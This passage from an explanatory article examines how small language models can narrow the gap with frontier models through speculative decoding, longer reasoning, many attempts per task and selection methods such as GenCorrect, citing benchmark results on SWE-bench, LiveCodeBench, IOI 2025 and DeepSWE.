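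Compressed attention reduces the gain in another way. With ordinary attention, reading the KV cache takes longer than the arithmetic, so several tokens can share one read. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) makes the cache much smaller but still compares every head's query with it. *The economics of speculative decoding* compares the two times for a model with DeepSeek V4 Flash's dimensions on NVIDIA's B200 server card, which can do about 281 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte. MLA needs about 242 operations per byte of cache for one token and 484 for two. The arithmetic therefore takes longer than the read once the first guess is added, and every further guess adds the full time of its attention arithmetic.

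Qwen3.8-27B is close to the ideal case for speculative decoding because it is dense and uses grouped-query attention where it keeps a full cache. But a small MoE model can still be faster. On a machine with 614 GB/s of memory bandwidth, generating 3.36 tokens per pass would raise the 27B model's maximum speed from 45 to about 150 tokens per second, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a maximum of about 400 without speculative decoding.

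### Spending the time on longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and many let the user choose how long the model thinks. Longer thinking can raise pass@1 because the model can test more ideas and correct more mistakes. The user gets one answer, so nobody has to choose between several.

Qwen3.8-27B runs at its highest thinking setting, "xhigh", by default. One user on Qwen's discussion page complained that this inflates the model's scores, and another pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 also ran at its maximum effort. The scores are therefore a fair comparison of the two models at maximum effort, but they don't apply to someone who lowers the setting to get faster answers.

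Qwen's 27B model does much more thinking than similar models. It used 160 million output tokens when Artificial Analysis ran it on an earlier version of its index, compared with a median of 43 million for similar models. On the November version, a task takes the model at least 40 minutes at 45 tokens per second. A 40% speed-up would cut that to at least 29 minutes, or let the model generate 40% more tokens in the same time. Speculative decoding can therefore make a high effort setting practical for a small model whose main drawback is slow reasoning.

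### A hundred attempts at each task

Sampling makes a model's answers vary, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. In *mini-coder*, Olmedo (2025) measured how much extra attempts help very small models. Olmedo recorded 400,000 sessions of Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B working on software issues, about 5.5 billion tokens, and trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 100.

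| Model | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B (the teacher) | 33.2 | 67.4 |
| mini-coder-4b | 26.8 | 60.2 |
| mini-coder-1.7b | 18.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, without this training | 4.0 | 25.1 |

With 100 attempts, the 4B model solved nearly twice as many tasks as its 30B teacher solved with one. But the teacher also improved with more attempts, and its lead grew from 6.4 points with one attempt each to 7.2 points with 100.

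The model failed all 100 attempts on 199 of the 500 tasks (39.8%). If every task had the same 26.8% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of 100 failures in a row on a given task would be 0.732¹⁰⁰, or about three in a hundred trillion, and the model would almost certainly have solved them all.

The 26.8% average therefore combines tasks the model solves on most attempts with tasks it almost never solves. Among the tasks it solved at least once, it succeeded on roughly 45% of attempts (26.8 / 60.2). If the model had a 3% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it would solve it at least once in 100 attempts 95% of the time, so its chance on most of the 199 unsolved tasks must be lower than that. More attempts help with tasks the model can solve but often gets wrong, but do very little when a task needs something the model lacks.

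Olmedo instead meant pass@100 to show how many tasks a model could learn from in reinforcement learning, which needs some successful attempts.

### Choosing the right attempt

Pass@n relies on the benchmark's hidden tests to identify a correct attempt. A programmer with 100 different fixes and no hidden tests has to choose one, and choosing at random lowers the success rate to pass@1.

Models choose among finished attempts better than chance, but Suvarna and colleagues found that they fall well short of a perfect judge. Extra attempts can still raise actual scores. For example, Han and colleagues' SWE-TRACE-30B rose from 63.5% to 71.2% with guided attempts.

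A common approach is to have the agent write its own tests and keep an attempt that passes them. Suppose 10 out of 100 attempts are right, and all of the right attempts pass the agent's tests, but so do 30% of the wrong ones. Picking at random from the 10 right and 27 wrong attempts that remain succeeds 27% of the time. If only 5% of the wrong attempts passed, the success rate would be 69%. Harder tasks produce fewer right attempts, so the tests have to be better at rejecting wrong ones.

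Another approach is to run two candidate programs on an input that makes their outputs differ and have the model judge which output is correct. This works well for a self-contained function but is harder for a change spread across a large program, where there may be no simple input to try and no obvious correct output.

Voting for the most common answer can also fail, because attempts by one model often share a mistake, especially when the model misreads an ambiguous request the same way each time. A test written by the same model can contain the same misreading.

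A system can also combine candidates instead of choosing one. *Model Fusion*, from the software company LiteLLM, reports that this approach solved 14 of 21 Terminal-Bench tasks, while one model working alone solved 9. The company ran each setup only once and warns that the result is only directional. The method also slowed the agent, with one turn in twenty taking about four minutes or longer.

### Five copies of a 27B model

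slee-persis, who claims that five Qwen3.8-27B models together match Claude Fable 5 on the hard LiveCodeBench problems, puts the cost at a fifth of Fable 5's, or a single graphics card. Five copies of one model have identical weights, so the card has to hold them only once.

*Une équipe de 5 modèles Qwen3.8-27B bat Fable 5 sur LiveCodeBench Hard*, a French news item, reports a similar result and may describe the same project. A team of five Qwen3.8-27B agents scored 9.6 on LiveCodeBench Hard, and Fable 5 scored 8.0. The team worked in Memdoor, a program that runs coding agents through predefined workflows of parallel tasks and checks.

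Fable 5 got its score from a single call, while the small model had five attempts and a checking process. The result suggests that a small model with several attempts and a good workflow can beat a single attempt by a large model on this kind of problem. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the workflow, or what Fable 5 would score with the same workflow.

LiveCodeBench also suits the method unusually well because each problem states exactly what the program must do and usually includes sample inputs and outputs. Agents can therefore run their programs and throw out those that fail.

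### A compact model at gold-medal level

Ficek and colleagues give much more detail about what extra attempts can do for a small model. They started with Nemotron-3 Nano, which has 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active, and tested it on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. Subtasks within each problem earn partial credit.

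The untrained model scored 130 out of 600 with one attempt at each problem. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised the score to 280, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 291. The researchers removed the IOI 2025 problems from the training data.

They then added a method called GenCorrect, which runs for up to five rounds on each problem:

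1. The model writes up to 200 candidate programs.
2. Software removes the invalid ones and picks 10 that differ from one another as much as possible.
3. The contest's judging system scores those 10 on each subtask.
4. The model receives the scores and three of the earlier programs, and writes the next 200 candidates.

Five rounds use all 50 submissions that contestants are allowed per problem. The final score was 468, above the 438.3 needed for a gold medal. The researchers also ran the method with a version of the 550B Nemotron-3 Ultra that they had fine-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning for coding.

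| Score on IOI 2025, out of 600 | 30B model | 550B model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 291 | 304 |
| Best of 200 attempts on each subtask | 461 | 505 |
| GenCorrect, first round | 361 | 344 |
| GenCorrect, five rounds | 468 | 502 |

The gap between the second and third rows comes from imperfect selection. The judging system scored only 10 of the 200 candidates in the first round, and the 30B model got 361 points, compared with 461 for perfect selection from 200 attempts. Four more rounds of feedback made up the difference.

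Extra attempts did not make up for the lack of training. The untrained 30B model scored 272 with perfect selection from 200 attempts, less than the trained model scored with one attempt.

The method requires a lot of computation. Five rounds of 200 candidates on six problems produce 6,000 programs. If each takes about 90,000 tokens, the average for the 550B model, the total is 540 million tokens. Bartlett measured 190 tokens per second on an RTX 3090 for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which has the same total and active parameter counts. At that speed, writing the programs one after another would take about a month. Generating many at once would be much faster, but a home card's memory limits how many can run together.

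The researchers also entered the 550B model unofficially in the 2026 contest, under the same time limits and submission rules as the contestants. It scored 535.4, above the best human score of 498.27, and used up to 760 NVIDIA server processors at once. To produce more candidates, they compressed its weights to 4 bits and used MTP, which made it 3.7 times as fast. A single attempt by the compressed model scored 52.8% on the 2025 problems, down from 59.4%, but they judged the extra candidates worth the lower accuracy.

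### Attempts at repository tasks

Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply outside competitive programming. The main reason for doubt is the judging system, which gives the model up to 50 reliable scores per problem, each showing which subtasks a program solved. The 30B model gained less on problems from the ICPC, a university contest where the judge reports only whether a program passed. It went from solving 8.6 of 12 problems in the first round to 9.4, and stopped improving after about three rounds.

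Some repository work has a check nearly as good. An agent can run many attempts and keep one that passes if a bug report comes with a failing test, if the job is to speed up a function without changing its results, or if a good test suite covers code that needs moving to a new library. Small models with extra attempts should do best on this kind of work.

Kim and colleagues found that most requests state the problem and little else, so the agent has to decide what a correct result would be. Existing tests can show that a change broke something, but they rarely cover new behaviour, so someone has to read the attempts. Reading five versions of a change can take longer than fixing the faults in one.

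Attempts at repository tasks also take longer. A DeepSWE task takes 50 minutes on average, so five attempts in a row would take more than four hours. Running them in parallel is difficult on one card. A 24 GB card running a 5-bit Qwen3.8-27B has room for 107,000 tokens of context. Five sessions sharing that would get about 21,000 each, too few for many repository tasks.

### Frontier models can use the same methods

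The strongest argument for small models is that each attempt costs less. Based on the costs per task that Artificial Analysis measured, the cost of one attempt by Claude Fable 5.2 would cover seven by Qwen3.8-27B or 45 by Inkling 2 Mini.

Results for larger models give an idea of what those attempts might achieve on repository tasks. Together AI's *GLM-5.3 vs. Claude Fable 5 on DeepSWE* (2026) reports these scores:

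| Model | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.7 | 77.1 | 84.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 69.0 | 81.1 | 87.6 |

With three more attempts, Fable 5 solved almost half the tasks it had failed on the first. If Qwen3.8-27B recovered the same share of its failures, it would go from 42.2% to about 70%, level with a single attempt by Fable 5. This estimate is probably too high, because mini-coder-4b needed 99 more attempts to recover a similar share. It also assumes that someone always picks the right attempt. A user who can do that for the small model can also do it for Fable 5, which would then solve 84.1% of tasks.

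GLM-5.3 tied with Fable 5 on the first attempt, pulled ahead with more attempts, and cost about a fifth as much, so retries do not always favour the most expensive model. When two models have the same pass@1, the one whose attempts vary more gains more from retries. Together AI hosts GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, so the company has an interest in the comparison.

Ficek and colleagues found that their 550B model led the 30B one by 13 points with one attempt and by 44 points with perfect selection from 200 attempts. Over five rounds of GenCorrect, the 550B model gained 158 points and the 30B model gained 108, so the larger model also seems to have made better use of the judge's feedback.

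A frontier model could also choose among a small model's attempts, since stronger models are better judges. But it would have to read the attempts, and in Jain's tests delegating even one attempt cost more than having Claude Opus 5.5 write the code itself.
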